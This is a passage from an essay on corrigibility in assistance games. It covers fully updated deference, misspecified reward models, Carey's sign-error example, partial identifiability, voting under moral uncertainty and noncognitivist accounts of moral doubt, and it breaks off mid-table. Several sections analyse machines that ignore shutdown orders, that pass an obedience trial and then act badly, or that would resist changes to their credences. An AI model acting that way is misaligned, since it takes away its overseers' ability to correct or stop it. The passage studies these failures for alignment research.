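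Russell also questioned the sixth policy itself. "Keep observing" is an action like any other, and it might use scarce resources or block a railway line. A machine that isn't sure people will accept this should ask them first, as in the original game.

Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops exploring when it no longer expects more evidence to be worth collecting, which can happen well before it is certain. It can predict this and protect itself in the meantime. He also argued that any learning rule people currently know how to state would end up far from human values. Even a perfect rule would produce a machine that didn't need correction rather than one that accepted it, so a single mistake in writing the rule would be permanent.

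In the hotel example, if the person never errs, asking is worth 21.45 and watching is worth 21.33, so the machine should ask, as Russell says. With an error rate of 1%, watching is worth more. Russell's argument for asking therefore holds only if the person is more reliable than the people an assistant is likely to work with, or if learning has a large enough downside to make asking worthwhile.

The two disagree most about whether a machine could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct. The error in Russell's example is harmless only if the reward function is close to the true one at the outcomes the machine would bring about. A good fit to past behaviour doesn't guarantee this. A function can fit nearly everything people have been seen to do and still give a terrible outcome a high score, because a machine that optimises it will search for outcomes unlike any that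 people have chosen before.

The reply that lost deference is harmless thus assumes that the learning procedure reaches the right answer once it has all the data. Arbital's *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, an essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes the plan behind many such procedures, which is to observe what users say and do, infer their preferences, and then improve the world according to those preferences. The "easy" version of the problem assumes unlimited data and computing power. Even then, someone has to specify how preferences, mistakes and circumstances together produce behaviour, because the same behaviour can come from a strange preference or a common error. Many researchers became interested in deference because they doubted that anyone could specify this correctly. They wanted a machine that would accept correction even if its designers had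 got the learning procedure wrong, and uncertainty within that procedure doesn't produce such a machine.

Another reply is that a good reasoner never finishes updating. Suppose a machine puts the chance that people will want to stop it at one in a billion, then sees frightened people trying to stop it. It would be more sensible for the machine to suspect that the correct hypothesis was missing from its list, and to look for new ones, than to conclude that something extraordinarily improbable has happened. But a Bayesian machine in an assistance game cannot do this unaided, because Bayes' theorem only redistributes probability among the hypotheses the machine started with, and a hypothesis that starts at zero stays there. The designer has to add a procedure that detects when every hypothesis fits badly.

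Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that the remaining errors would often be catastrophic. If people urgently ask a machine to stop, their request is evidence that carrying on would be disastrous. The machine should then raise its estimate of that risk, and when the possible disaster is large, even a small increase may be enough to make it stop. A machine that carried on regardless would have to be badly confused about what people want, or largely indifferent to it. Thorstad argues that those who expect catastrophes of this kind have yet to defend that assumption, which is much stronger than the familiar claim that machines won't always do what people want.

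This demand for evidence about catastrophes is fair, but it is less reassuring about ordinary mistakes. A machine can be slightly wrong about a person and still overrule them regularly, and asking it to stop helps only if it interprets the request correctly.

### Wrong models of the person

In 2017, two early papers examined what happens when the machine's model is wrong. In their simulation, Milli and colleagues gave the machine a list of features that either left out some the person cared about or included extra ones the person ignored.

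| The machine's features | Obedience compared with a correct model | Value to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Some are missing | Too low | Can be lower than if the machine always obeyed |
| Some are irrelevant | Higher | Higher than if it always obeyed, and eventually as high as with a correct model |

A machine that lacks a relevant feature can mistake a sensible order for an error. Suppose three hotels score −1, 0 and 1 on both price and location. No set of weights on these two features makes the middle hotel the single best. If the person orders it anyway, perhaps because it is the only quiet one, a machine whose model leaves out noise treats the order as an error and overrules the person. Milli and colleagues prove that a machine of this type never follows an order that no weights could make optimal, even if it is the first order it receives. A machine with extra features can find weights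 that explain almost any order, so it defers to the person until the data show that the extra features don't matter.

A wrong estimate of the person's rationality does less damage in this setting. If the machine uses the single set of weights that best fits the orders, misjudging how noisy the person is scales all the weights by the same factor and leaves their ranking of the actions unchanged. A machine that averages over its whole posterior is optimal when its model is right, but misjudging the person's rationality can change its ranking.

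Milli and colleagues also propose a way to detect missing features. The machine obeys the first ten orders unconditionally. For each one, it works out what it would have done had it received no other orders. With the right features, it would nearly always have done what the person ordered. If it would often have done something else, its list of features is probably incomplete, so it goes on obeying. In the simulations, this machine did better than the original when features were missing and equally well when they weren't.

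The reward function itself can also contain a mistake, which a test of this kind may not find. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example with one wrong sign (CIRL is the original abbreviation for assistance games). A hidden parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The machine can take a safe path worth 1 or a risky path worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. In one case out of ten, a programmer has written a plus instead of the minus, so the machine's reward function gives the risky path a value of 2 + 52θ.

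The faulty machine values the risky path at either 2 or 54, and takes it whatever the person orders. In 5% of all cases, the machine is faulty and θ is 1, which results in a loss of 50. These losses lower the average by 2.5, and the other cases can't offset that because none of them is worth more than 2.

Carey then adds an off switch along the risky path, which makes no difference. The person's order to shut down is good evidence about θ, and the machine may well draw the right conclusion from it. But the wrong sign makes carrying on look better than shutting down for both values of θ. The machine could learn θ perfectly and still ignore the order, because learning θ doesn't correct the sign.

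Several repairs work only in part:

- If designers force the machine to obey shutdown orders, the person can order the safe path and then use the switch if the machine disobeys. This is worth 0.9 on average. But if there is a route that avoids the switch, the faulty machine takes it.
- If the machine gets a large reward for shutting down, a machine without the fault shuts down too, and is useless.
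- If shutting down earns exactly what the machine expected from continuing, the switch works when avoiding it costs the machine a little, and fails when avoiding it gains the machine a little.

The earlier theorems give no protection in Carey's example because they assume that the machine has the correct posterior over θ given a correct reward function, and a programming error breaks that assumption. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module, simple enough for designers to verify separately, that works even if the rest of the system contains serious mistakes. *The Veto Variable* discusses another approach that doesn't rely on uncertainty, in which training directly rewards deference and penalises attempts to avoid shutdown.

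Carey also shows how a machine could pass the test that Milli and colleagues propose and still be dangerous. Suppose the machine records a good action and a bad one as the same action. It predicts perfectly whenever the person chooses the good action, but once the trial period ends, it performs the bad one every time. If the good action was shutting down, the machine will ignore shutdown orders from then on.

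Both papers use small artificial examples, and Carey chose the payoffs to make the failure severe. The examples show that these failures are possible and how they happen, but not how often they would occur in a real assistant.

### How much small errors matter

Later researchers have studied more kinds of error and measured their effects. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, consider a machine that is wrong about which options the person was choosing between. A shopper notices an expensive packet of peanuts because of its bright packaging and buys it without seeing the cheaper, larger packet beside it. A machine that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that the shopper likes bright packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

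Freedman and colleagues tested this in four simulated grids with a goal and patches of lava. A simulated person chose the best route from one set of options, while the machine assumed a different set. The machine tended to become overconfident when it left out options that the person had, and underconfident when it included options that the person didn't have.

The results were by far the worst when the person's and the machine's sets of routes each contained some that the other lacked, and only the machine's set contained the best route. The average loss was then about 2.1, compared with 0.2 or less in the two most similar conditions, and the largest loss was nearly 25. The person's choice in such cases can be the worst of the options the machine assumes were available, so the machine infers the opposite of what the person wants. For example, if someone crosses lava because they see no way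 around it, the machine may infer that they were seeking it out.

The assumed type of irrationality also matters. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports that people's departures from rationality sometimes make their preferences harder to infer and sometimes easier, provided that the machine models the departure correctly. If it instead models everyone as noisily rational, the harm to inference is much greater than the differences the irrationalities themselves cause. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because they can't see a better one further away, and the machine infers that they place little value on the better one.

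Researchers have reached different conclusions about how worrying this is. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show that tiny, specially constructed biases in behaviour can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. But they also show that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person. Their experiments with simulated and human data support the more hopeful result. If it holds for real assistants, a more accurate understanding of human psychology would steadily improve them.

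Skalse and Abate (2024) are less hopeful in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They work out exactly which differences between real and assumed behaviour keep the error below a chosen limit, and conclude that very mild mistakes in the model can produce very large errors in the reward. Both papers find that small mistakes can be disastrous, but they differ on whether the safe cases are typical, which probably depends on the kind of mistake. The machine cannot resolve this by collecting more data, because a machine with the wrong model uses that same model to interpret the new data.

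A machine can also lose its uncertainty because of the way it computes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* simulates four machines that learn a person's tastes from the same 30 noisy comparisons and then decide whether to defer. Across 1,000 runs, the machine that kept only its single best estimate never deferred. The other three, which kept an approximate range of possibilities, deferred in some of the runs, with little difference among them.

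This is consistent with Milli and colleagues' finding that a machine with a single best estimate is especially obedient at first, because their machine already has the order when it decides and uses it to form the estimate. In the signalling game, the machine has to decide whether to wait for a further answer, and a machine that keeps no record of its doubt calculates no benefit from waiting.

### When certainty is justified

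A machine can be too sure even when its arithmetic is correct. Suppose we change the hotel example so that a booking site displays this kind of hotel prominently, which affects every reaction the machine observes. All its estimates of U are then too high or too low by the same unknown amount, which has a standard deviation of 20. If someone asks the person directly, they think about the hotel more carefully and the effect disappears.

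| After 63 observations, with the mean at 10 | A machine that ignores the shared error | A machine that allows for it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation, s | 5 | 18.3 |
| Probability that the booking is bad | 2% | 29% |
| Δ | 0.04 | 3.4 |
| Error rate above which deferring is worse | 0.4% | 20% |

Averaging over many observations cancels independent errors but does not reduce an error that all the observations share. The first machine has treated 63 repetitions of one bias as 63 separate pieces of evidence. It should still be asking, but it would overrule a person who is right 99% of the time.

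Designers can address this by having the machine consider more ways it might be wrong. Its model can include features that may turn out not to matter, options the person may not have noticed, and errors that many observations may share. The results of Milli and colleagues suggest that extra features do little harm in the long run, because the machine learns to ignore them. By contrast, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that inflating the machine's uncertainty beyond what its evidence supported made it less useful. But Carey points out that a machine can't reason about every possible reward function and every possible world, so designers will always leave something out, and it may be something that matters.

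Whether an assistant's uncertainty should shrink therefore depends on where its confidence comes from. A person's taste in hotels is easy to learn safely because the choices come up often, the person can say afterwards whether they liked the hotel, and a mistake means one bad night. If the assistant has predicted many such choices correctly, including some where its competing hypotheses predicted different choices, it has good reason to stop asking, and the person would probably find further questions a nuisance.

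The plan to stop climate change by turning the sky orange is different because nobody has ever chosen between an orange sky and a blue one, and nobody could reverse the choice after seeing the result. The machine can only extrapolate from people's other choices, using its model of people. It could collect millions of observations about hotels, paperclips and peanuts and become very confident about the sky, but most of that confidence would come from the model.

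## Uncertainty that no observation can remove

Learning weakens a machine's reason to defer, so designers might try to give it uncertainty that no data can remove, hoping it will never stop asking. This fails for a machine that maximises expected reward, because it acts as if it had no such uncertainty.

### Acting on the average

Suppose the machine gives probability P(i) to each of several reward functions rᵢ. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and a history h is everything that happens when the machine follows that rule. The expected reward of a policy is

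V(π) = Σᵢ P(i) · Σₕ P(h | π, i) · rᵢ(h).

The term P(h | π, i) lets events depend on which reward function is correct, as they would if someone who knew the answer reacted to the machine's plans. Now suppose that nothing that happens depends on it. The term is then the same for every i, so we can write it as P(h | π) and move it outside the sum over reward functions:

V(π) = Σₕ P(h | π) · Σᵢ P(i) · rᵢ(h) = Σₕ P(h | π) · r̄(h),

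where r̄ is the average of the reward functions, weighted by their probabilities. Every policy has the same value under r̄ as under the full distribution. The machine therefore does exactly what it would do if it were certain that r̄ was correct.

Ramachandran and Amir proved this for problems with finitely many states in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007). Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues extend the proof to continuous states in *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) and build a learning method on it. They train a system on examples of behaviour paired with known rewards, and show that with enough data its output approaches the average reward given the behaviour it observes. The output is a single number for each state, so the system would give the same number to a state that is certainly worth 4 and to one that may be worth 10 or −5, if the average for the second is also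 4.

### The same doubt with different people

Suppose a machine assigns 60% probability to a reward function under which an action is worth +10, and 40% to one under which it is worth −5. Switching off is worth 0 under both.

| The machine's choice | If the action is worth +10 | If the action is worth −5 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −5 | 4 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
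| Defer to a person who knows the answer | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Defer to a person who approves half the time, whatever the answer | 5 | −2.5 | 2 |

The machine is equally unsure in every row, and whether deferring is worth 6 or 2 depends only on how the person's decision relates to the right answer. If the person is right with probability q, deferring is worth 8q − 2, so the machine should defer only to someone who is right more than three-quarters of the time.

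When the person in the last row refuses, the probabilities stay at 60% and 40%, so the machine still expects a value of 4 from acting. A machine whose uncertainty nobody can resolve therefore acts as if it were certain that the action is worth 4, even though neither possible value is 4.

The same holds for the bed nets if Alice's decision is no evidence about what she ought to do. The machine could still have another reason to wait for her, because people value making such decisions for themselves. A good reward function would count that, and in the example it would make waiting the better choice if making the decision herself were worth more than 2 to Alice. But that reason doesn't come from uncertainty, so a machine with no moral doubts would have it too.

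### Arbital's dilemma

People's behaviour gives the machine a reason to accept shutdown only if that behaviour depends on which utility function is correct, but then the machine can learn the correct function by watching them. Arbital discusses whether designers could avoid this problem by making it impossible to observe which of the two remaining candidates, U₂ and U₃, is correct.

The designers might try to make behaviour ambiguous, so that people do the same thing whichever function is correct and score well on both. In the earlier table, people scored 60 on either function, while the machine's best compromise scored only 55. If people earned both scores by doing the same thing, a more capable machine could do it too. Its best compromise would then score at least 60, and shutting down would have no advantage.

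The designers could also make the correct function independent of human behaviour. The machine would then stay uncertain, but it could learn nothing about the function from people, as with the person who approves half the time, and it would optimise the average of U₂ and U₃.

This argument assumes that whatever people know about the correct function shows up in something the machine can observe, which isn't always true. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a simple proof using two possible worlds that produce identical records but call for different actions. A procedure that sees only the record and picks the right action in one world with probability x will behave the same way in the other, where it is right with probability at most 1 − x. It is therefore wrong at least half the time in at least one of the two worlds, however long the record is.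 For example, a person might have sent the same messages and reported the same feelings in both worlds, but have a different preference about commitment in each that they have not yet expressed.

A machine can't tell the two worlds apart by watching alone, so asking remains worth more than acting, no matter how much it has watched. This is the strongest case for lasting deference, but reliable direct statements from the person can remove the doubt. Once the person has answered, the machine has no further reason to ask about that preference.

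### What behaviour leaves open

Researchers call a reward function "partially identifiable" when the data are consistent with several candidates. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) call these candidates the feasible set and point out that most existing methods pick one arbitrarily and proceed as if it were correct.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, or adding 3 to each, leaves the best policy unchanged. Other differences stay hidden until the world changes. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from sequences of choices. Let r(s, a) be the reward for taking action a in state s, and let h be any function that gives each state a number. Then

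r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[h(s′)] − h(s)

predicts the same behaviour as r, where s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. What the new function adds on entering a state, it takes away on leaving.

Suppose that h is 5 in a park and 0 everywhere else, and ignore discounting. The altered function adds 5 for entering the park through the gate and subtracts 5 for leaving. Everyone who enters also leaves, so the original and altered functions predict the same walks. Then the council closes the park, and the gate opens onto a building site. The altered function still adds 5 for going through the gate but no longer subtracts 5 for leaving. A machine using it might start sending people through the building site.

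Data from different environments can reduce ambiguity about a person's rewards. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that observing someone in two environments with sufficiently different dynamics identifies their rewards up to a constant. A system can also be useful in familiar conditions even if some ambiguity remains. Rawat and Rust describe a model that learned travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

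Beliefs create further ambiguity. Someone who walks past a restaurant may dislike it or may think it is closed. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies what an observer can still predict when an agent's model of the world is only partly identifiable.

### When the person may be irrational

More environments don't help if the machine is also unsure how rational the person is. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use the word "planner" for whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour, including all their skill, biases and mistakes. The machine sees only the behaviour and has to infer both the planner and the reward function. Suppose that someone always books hotels near the station. At least three explanations fit perfectly:

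| What the person wants | How the person chooses |
|---|---|
| A hotel near the station | Always takes the best option |
| A hotel far from the station | Always takes the worst option |
| Nothing in particular | Books near the station regardless |

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward function is compatible with every pattern of behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and produces that pattern. They assume that the machine can already predict what the person would do in every situation, so it would learn nothing from watching the person any longer.

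Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation would not single out the true one. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. The strange explanations in the table have short programs, because each needs little more than a description of the behaviour itself. A realistic account of someone's wants and biases is longer, and it has an opposite of about the same length, in which the person wants the reverse and the planner reverses it back, producing the same behaviour. This part of the argument depends on using a reasonable programming language, since somebody could design one in which the true account is short. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that nobody has settled what counts as reasonable.

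A Bayesian machine can still compute a posterior, but it can't use its observations to distinguish between these explanations. If two of them predict all the behaviour equally well, Bayes' theorem multiplies both probabilities by the same number, and their ratio stays where the designers set it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that designers must add "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they choose. They compare this to Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. They also note that people often agree about who is being irrational, which suggests that people share some assumptions of this kind.

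Schwarzer and colleagues' method starts from behaviour whose rewards are already known, so it doesn't have to guess the planner. It scores close to the maximum on an earlier benchmark for learning from flawed behaviour. But the new behaviour must come from the same distribution as the training examples, and somebody must know the rewards in those examples. Researchers can set the rewards themselves for a robot moving objects, but nobody has a set of examples labelled with the correct answer to Alice's question.

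Weaker assumptions about people leave more uncertainty about their values. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person who is still learning to choose well. If the machine assumes only that the person's average shortfall from the best choice eventually disappears, it can generally learn which action is best in each situation, but not how the other actions compare. For example, a machine that has learned only someone's favourite hotel in each city can't determine which other hotel to book when the favourite is full.

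The preferences an assistant tries to identify may also not exist. Developers train many language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's choices between possible responses. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some of these choices express no real preference, since behavioural scientists have long found that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that an assistance game can represent uncertainty about which utility function a person has, but not about whether the person has one.

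### Interpreting a refusal

This leftover doubt does not necessarily keep the machine deferring, because a person's refusal is also behaviour, and the machine needs a planner to interpret it.

In the earlier example, the action is worth +10 or −5. If the machine considers two planners equally likely, whichever reward function is correct, it has to average over both. Under the first planner, the person approves the action only if it is good, so deferring is worth 6. Under the second, the person approves it only if it is bad, so deferring is worth −2. Deferring is therefore worth 2 on average, the same as with a person who approves half the time. Deferring beats acting only if the machine is more than 75% sure of the first planner.

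Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that this confidence has to come from an assumption the designers build in. If the machine uses the same planner to interpret ordinary life, it can learn from the person's other choices too. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) assumes that anyone who knew both a person's behaviour and their irrationalities could deduce their preferences. So Arbital's dilemma returns. An assumption strong enough to make the machine respect a refusal will usually also let it learn from everything else the person does, but without such an assumption, a refusal gives it no information about what the person wants.

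Between these extremes, designers could assume that people are reliable when they answer a direct question about a serious matter and unreliable when they book hotels. The machine would then learn much more by asking than by watching. This is plausible for some questions, and the machine would defer to people for longer. But it would only slow the learning, because the machine can also collect answers to direct questions.

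The remaining uncertainty is still dangerous. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt a theorem about corrupted rewards to show that, without assumptions about the planner, no policy is safe, because whatever the machine does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour makes the result at least half as bad as the worst possible. This gives people a good reason to want a veto, but it doesn't give the machine a reason to obey one, because the machine has already averaged over the reward functions that worry them.

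### Voting instead of averaging

The machine averages over the candidate reward functions because it maximises expected reward. Other decision rules handle uncertainty differently. Lazzati and Metelli, for example, assign no probabilities to the candidates and choose the option with the smallest worst-case loss. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, keep the probabilities but replace averaging with voting.

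Their agents have credences in two moral theories. The utilitarian theory counts everyone who comes to harm, while the deontological theory counts only harm that the agent itself causes, and treats some ways of causing it as worse than others. The designer sets the credences, perhaps from a survey, and nothing the agents observe changes them, so the agents act under moral uncertainty that never resolves.

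Ecoffet and Lehman turned to voting because nobody knows how to compare the two theories' units. If a designer multiplies all the deontological scores by ten, the theory's ranking of the options stays the same, but an agent that averages the scores behaves differently. They propose giving each theory influence in proportion to the agent's credence in it, whatever its units, and test two voting rules.

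In Nash voting, a separate learning program represents each theory. Both programs get the same budget of votes for each episode and use it to vote for or against the available actions. The system weights the votes by credence and takes the action with the highest total. Each program learns to vote strategically against the other.

Variance voting removes the strategy. The system calculates Qᵢ(a), the total score that theory i can expect after action a, and adds up the theories' scores after putting them on a common scale:

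total for a = Σᵢ Cᵢ · (Qᵢ(a) − μᵢ) / σᵢ,

where Cᵢ is the theory's credence, μᵢ is its average score for the available actions, and σᵢ measures how widely its scores typically spread.

They tested these rules in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit X people unless the agent intervenes.

| Test | Nash voting | Variance voting |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can divert the trolley so that it hits one person | The theory with the higher credence wins, however large X is | Diverts more readily as X grows |
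| Diverting hits two people, and the agent can also push a large man into the trolley's path | Pushes or does nothing, and practically never takes the compromise of diverting | Diverts when the credences are fairly close |
| The agent must lie to a guard before it can push the man | Almost never lies without then pushing | Almost never lies without then pushing |
| The first test, plus a "doomsday" action that both theories reject | The extra action makes no difference | Diverts less often |

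Nash voting responds somewhat better to the stakes when an episode contains two trolley problems, because each program can save votes in case the second matters more. The guard test shows why designers of such agents must be careful about how they estimate each theory's future scores. A standard learning method calculated the utilitarian estimate as if the agent would go on to push the man. The agent often told the lie and then didn't push him, which is worse than doing nothing under the deontological theory and no better under the utilitarian one.

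In the doomsday test, the extra action scores −300 on the utilitarian theory and −10 on the deontological one. This widens the spread of the utilitarian scores much more, so dividing by the spread reduces the utilitarian theory's influence on the choice between the other actions. Suppose the problem is a single choice, with equal credences and X spread evenly between 1 and 10. Without the doomsday action, the agent diverts the trolley if X is above about 6. Adding the action raises that threshold to 32, which is outside the range of X.

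None of the tests includes an off switch, but we can apply the rules to the earlier example. Suppose the action scores +10 under one theory, which has 60% credence, and −5 under the other. The machine can act, switch off, or defer to a person who approves half the time. Under both theories, the score for deferring is exactly halfway between the scores for acting and switching off. Under variance voting, acting gets a total of 0.24, deferring 0, and switching off −0.24. Under Nash voting, the whole budget of the theory with the higher credence goes to acting. The machine acts without asking under either rule.

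Variance voting sometimes leads to a different decision from averaging. If the credences are 40% for +10 and 60% for −5, averaging still favours acting, which has an expected value of 4 − 3 = 1, while variance voting favours switching off. The machine is more cautious in this case, but it isn't deferring to the person, because it switches itself off whether or not they want it to.

Changing the person's approval rate wouldn't help. In Ecoffet and Lehman's model, the theories disagree about how good each outcome is, but they share one description of what will happen, including what any person would do. A weighted sum therefore always ranks deferring somewhere between acting and switching off, never above both. Ecoffet and Lehman show that when the spreads are constant, variance voting is still the same as maximising a single reward function, with each theory given the weight Cᵢ/σᵢ.

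Deferring would win the vote if the person approved the action when the first theory was correct and refused it when the second was. Deferring would then score as highly as acting under the first theory, and as highly as switching off under the second. But averaging also favours deferring to such a person, by 6 to 4, so voting leads to the same choice. The person's answer would also be evidence about which theory was correct, and a machine that learned from it could no longer keep its credences fixed.

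Ecoffet and Lehman give designers a way to correct these agents by training each one across a wide range of credences, so that designers can later change the credences without retraining it. In their training procedure for variance voting, however, the credences change only between episodes, so the agent never has to choose whether to allow a change. A more far-sighted agent would judge a proposed change by its current credences, and by that standard the new credences would usually lead to worse decisions. It would then have the same motive to resist that Arbital describes in a machine whose programmers want to change its learning rule.

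## Noncognitivist accounts that treat moral uncertainty like belief

Ecoffet and Lehman call the fixed weights in their agents "credences". A cognitivist can take the word literally, but noncognitivists need another account of what the weights measure, and that account affects whether the weights should change when someone learns something new. Some leading accounts leave room for such a change, even though noncognitivists think there is no moral fact for the evidence to be about, because a large part of moral doubt on these accounts is ordinary factual doubt. On others, the dispute is about what makes something evidence.

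### Smith's challenge

In *Evaluation, Uncertainty, and Motivation* (2002), Michael Smith points out that moral judgments vary in three ways. Certitude is how confident a person is in the judgment, importance is how much they think is at stake, and robustness is how stable their confidence is under new information. Certitude and robustness can vary independently. MacAskill and colleagues describe someone who holds strong moral opinions but changes them after reading each newspaper. They also describe someone who starts out doubting that insects have rights, reads a great deal, and ends up exactly as doubtful, but with a level of doubt that new information is much less likely to change.

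Desires seem to vary only in strength and in stability over time. Stability can represent robustness, but then strength has to represent both certitude and importance.

Suppose Alice is 90% sure that supporting a local choir is worth 10 on some scale of moral value, and 10% sure that protecting insects is worth 90. If she is wrong about either, it is worth nothing. Each has an expected value of 9, so she may feel equally drawn to both. Now suppose she could also give to a third cause that is certainly worth 9. Settling her doubt first would raise the expected value of her choice by 0.9 if she is choosing between that cause and the choir, but by 8.1 if she is choosing between that cause and the insects. A desire with a strength of 9 doesn't capture this difference. A machine loses the same information when it replaces a distribution over reward functions with the average.

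Noncognitivists could add structure by saying that to value something is to want to want it. Certitude might then be the strength of the higher desire, and importance the strength of the lower one. Smith objects that the opposite assignment would be just as reasonable. Lenman (2003), summarising Smith in *Non-Cognitivism and the Dimensions of Evaluative Judgement*, explains that the proposal also predicts the wrong behaviour. Only the higher desire moves anyone, because the lower one is merely a desire the person would like to have. People would therefore always act on great confidence about something minor over faint confidence about something momentous, but they don't always do so. MacAskill and colleagues add the case of a demon who will harm your family unless you want to keep your promises. You would then strongly want to want to keep them, without becoming any surer that you ought to.

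Most replies to Smith look for something else that can vary independently of strength, though *Attitudinal Ambivalence* appeals to conflict between attitudes instead.

### Beliefs about an ideal adviser

One solution is to say that a moral judgment combines a desire with an ordinary belief. In the simplest version, a utilitarian who judges that a vegetarian diet is right approves of whatever maximises happiness and believes that the diet does so. The judgment's certitude is the strength of this belief, and its importance is the strength of the approval. MacAskill and colleagues object that this captures doubt about whether the diet maximises happiness, but not doubt about whether maximising happiness is what matters.

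For Lenman, the belief is about what an improved version of oneself, perhaps fully informed and very clever, would wish. To judge that I ought to keep my promises is to want to act as my improved self would wish, and to believe that it would wish me to keep them. Certitude is my confidence in that belief, and importance is the strength of the improved self's wish. Lenman is quite sure that an improved Lenman would like him to give up smoking, but has no idea whether it thinks he should be married by now. He could be sure about the smoking but care little about following the advice, which is how he explains weakness of will.

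Ridge (2003), in *Certitude, Importance and Robustness for Non-Cognitivists*, gives a similar answer and explains why it is still noncognitivist. Moral judgments always involve some belief about an adviser, but no particular description of the adviser is part of what the judgments mean. Each person's desires determine whose advice counts. Ridge uses Richard Holton's example of the Muggletonians, a religious sect that considered knowledge and reason pernicious. They would have regarded their fully informed selves as more like Satan than like good advisers, yet they made moral judgments like everyone else.

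This account fits an assistance game well. Each hypothesis about what an improved Alice would want is a reward function. The numbers in the function represent importance, and the probability the machine assigns to it represents certitude. Alice's doubt about the bed nets becomes doubt about what she would want if she could think more clearly. She already knows the relevant facts about malaria, but she doesn't know how being much cleverer would change her.

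A machine could gather evidence on that question by observing how Alice changes her mind when she has time to reflect, and how similar people have changed theirs. Her actual choices are also evidence if they are a noisy version of what her improved self would want. Some doubt may remain because nobody can observe the improved Alice directly, but it is the same sort of doubt that arises in predicting what anyone would do in unfamiliar circumstances.

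The problem of fully updated deference then applies to morality as much as to hotels. If a machine came to know more than Alice about what her improved self would want, it would have little reason to wait for her answer. The machine could also rely on the wrong adviser. A machine that assumed everyone accepts the advice of a fully informed self would serve a Muggletonian by doing what the Muggletonian thought Satan would recommend. To avoid this, the machine would have to learn which adviser the person accepts, and the person may be unsure of that as well.

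### Doubt about the adviser

MacAskill and colleagues argue that, whatever factual description we give of an adviser, someone can be certain what that adviser would approve of and still doubt that it is right. *Fallibility for Expressivists*, by Beddor, develops a version of this worry that Andy Egan raised. Suppose Ava has written an essay arguing that eating meat is wrong. She thinks her belief might be mistaken even if it would survive full information and careful reflection. If "might be mistaken" meant "might not survive full information and careful reflection", she would be contradicting herself, but her thought seems coherent.

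Simon Blackburn, the quasi-realist, replies that replacing a false belief with a true one is itself an improvement, so a fully improved Ava could not be mistaken. Beddor objects that this is circular because it explains moral error in terms of improvement, and improvement in terms of avoiding moral error. The circularity would also be a practical problem for a machine, which would need to know the moral answer before it could tell which changes to Alice were improvements.

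Lenman has a better reply to part of the problem. If I doubt my adviser, I may be doubting whether it would endorse its own role, since becoming fully informed might convince me that full information is overrated. This is another factual question that evidence could bear on. But more than one adviser can endorse its own role. A fully informed self and a devout, ignorant self may be equally pleased with how much they know. Someone torn between them could know that each approves of itself and still not know which to follow.

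In 2003, Ridge doubted that this leftover uncertainty mattered much. He argued that people understand the question of how sure they are that pleasure is good for its own sake, but that it is unclear what it would mean to ask how confident they are in their concept of goodness as what God would command. This argument seems hasty, because a believer who is losing faith in divine commands as a guide to life might understand the second question, even while remaining certain what the commands are.

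Ridge's later version adds the strength of the person's desire to follow the adviser, compared with their other desires. Shiller's *The Problem of Other Attitudes* explains the change with an example about fish. Someone who disapproves of killing conscious things, and who doesn't know whether fish are conscious, has an ordinary factual doubt. But they might instead be sure that fish aren't conscious, believe that fish still have desires of some kind not to be harmed, and wonder whether that is enough to make killing them wrong. In this second case Ridge appeals to indifference, which means roughly that the unsure person doesn't feel strongly for or against killing such creatures.

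MacAskill and colleagues show that this makes moral confidence depend on unrelated desires. Suppose a person's desire to follow the adviser has a strength of 6 and their other desires average 3, so its relative strength is 2. The person then falls in love, which raises the average of the other desires to 4. The relative strength falls to 1.5, so on Ridge's account the person has become less sure about morality. A stronger craving for ice cream would have the same effect. Ridge could use absolute strength instead, but then depression, which weakens desires generally, would reduce moral confidence. He chose relative strength to avoid that result.

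There is also no obvious way to convert a desire into a number between 0 and 1. Complete indifference could be 0, but nothing corresponds to 1, because however much someone wants a thing, they could always want it more. This makes it hard to explain how a person can be surer that 2 + 2 = 4 than that utilitarianism is true. Ridge eventually abandoned the account.

An assistant built on the indifference account would also misunderstand Alice. It would treat her doubt as a weak desire, recording a small reward instead of a spread of possible rewards. If she were unsure whether insects mattered enormously or not at all, the assistant would record that she cared about them a little. Because it would have no record of her doubt, it would assign no value to letting her think further, and no observation could resolve the doubt.

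### Being for

Mark Schroeder introduced the attitude of "being for" to solve a different problem, which concerns the word "not". If to think something wrong is simply to disapprove of it, noncognitivists have too few states of mind to go round:

| What Ava thinks | Described as disapproval | Described as being for |
|---|---|---|
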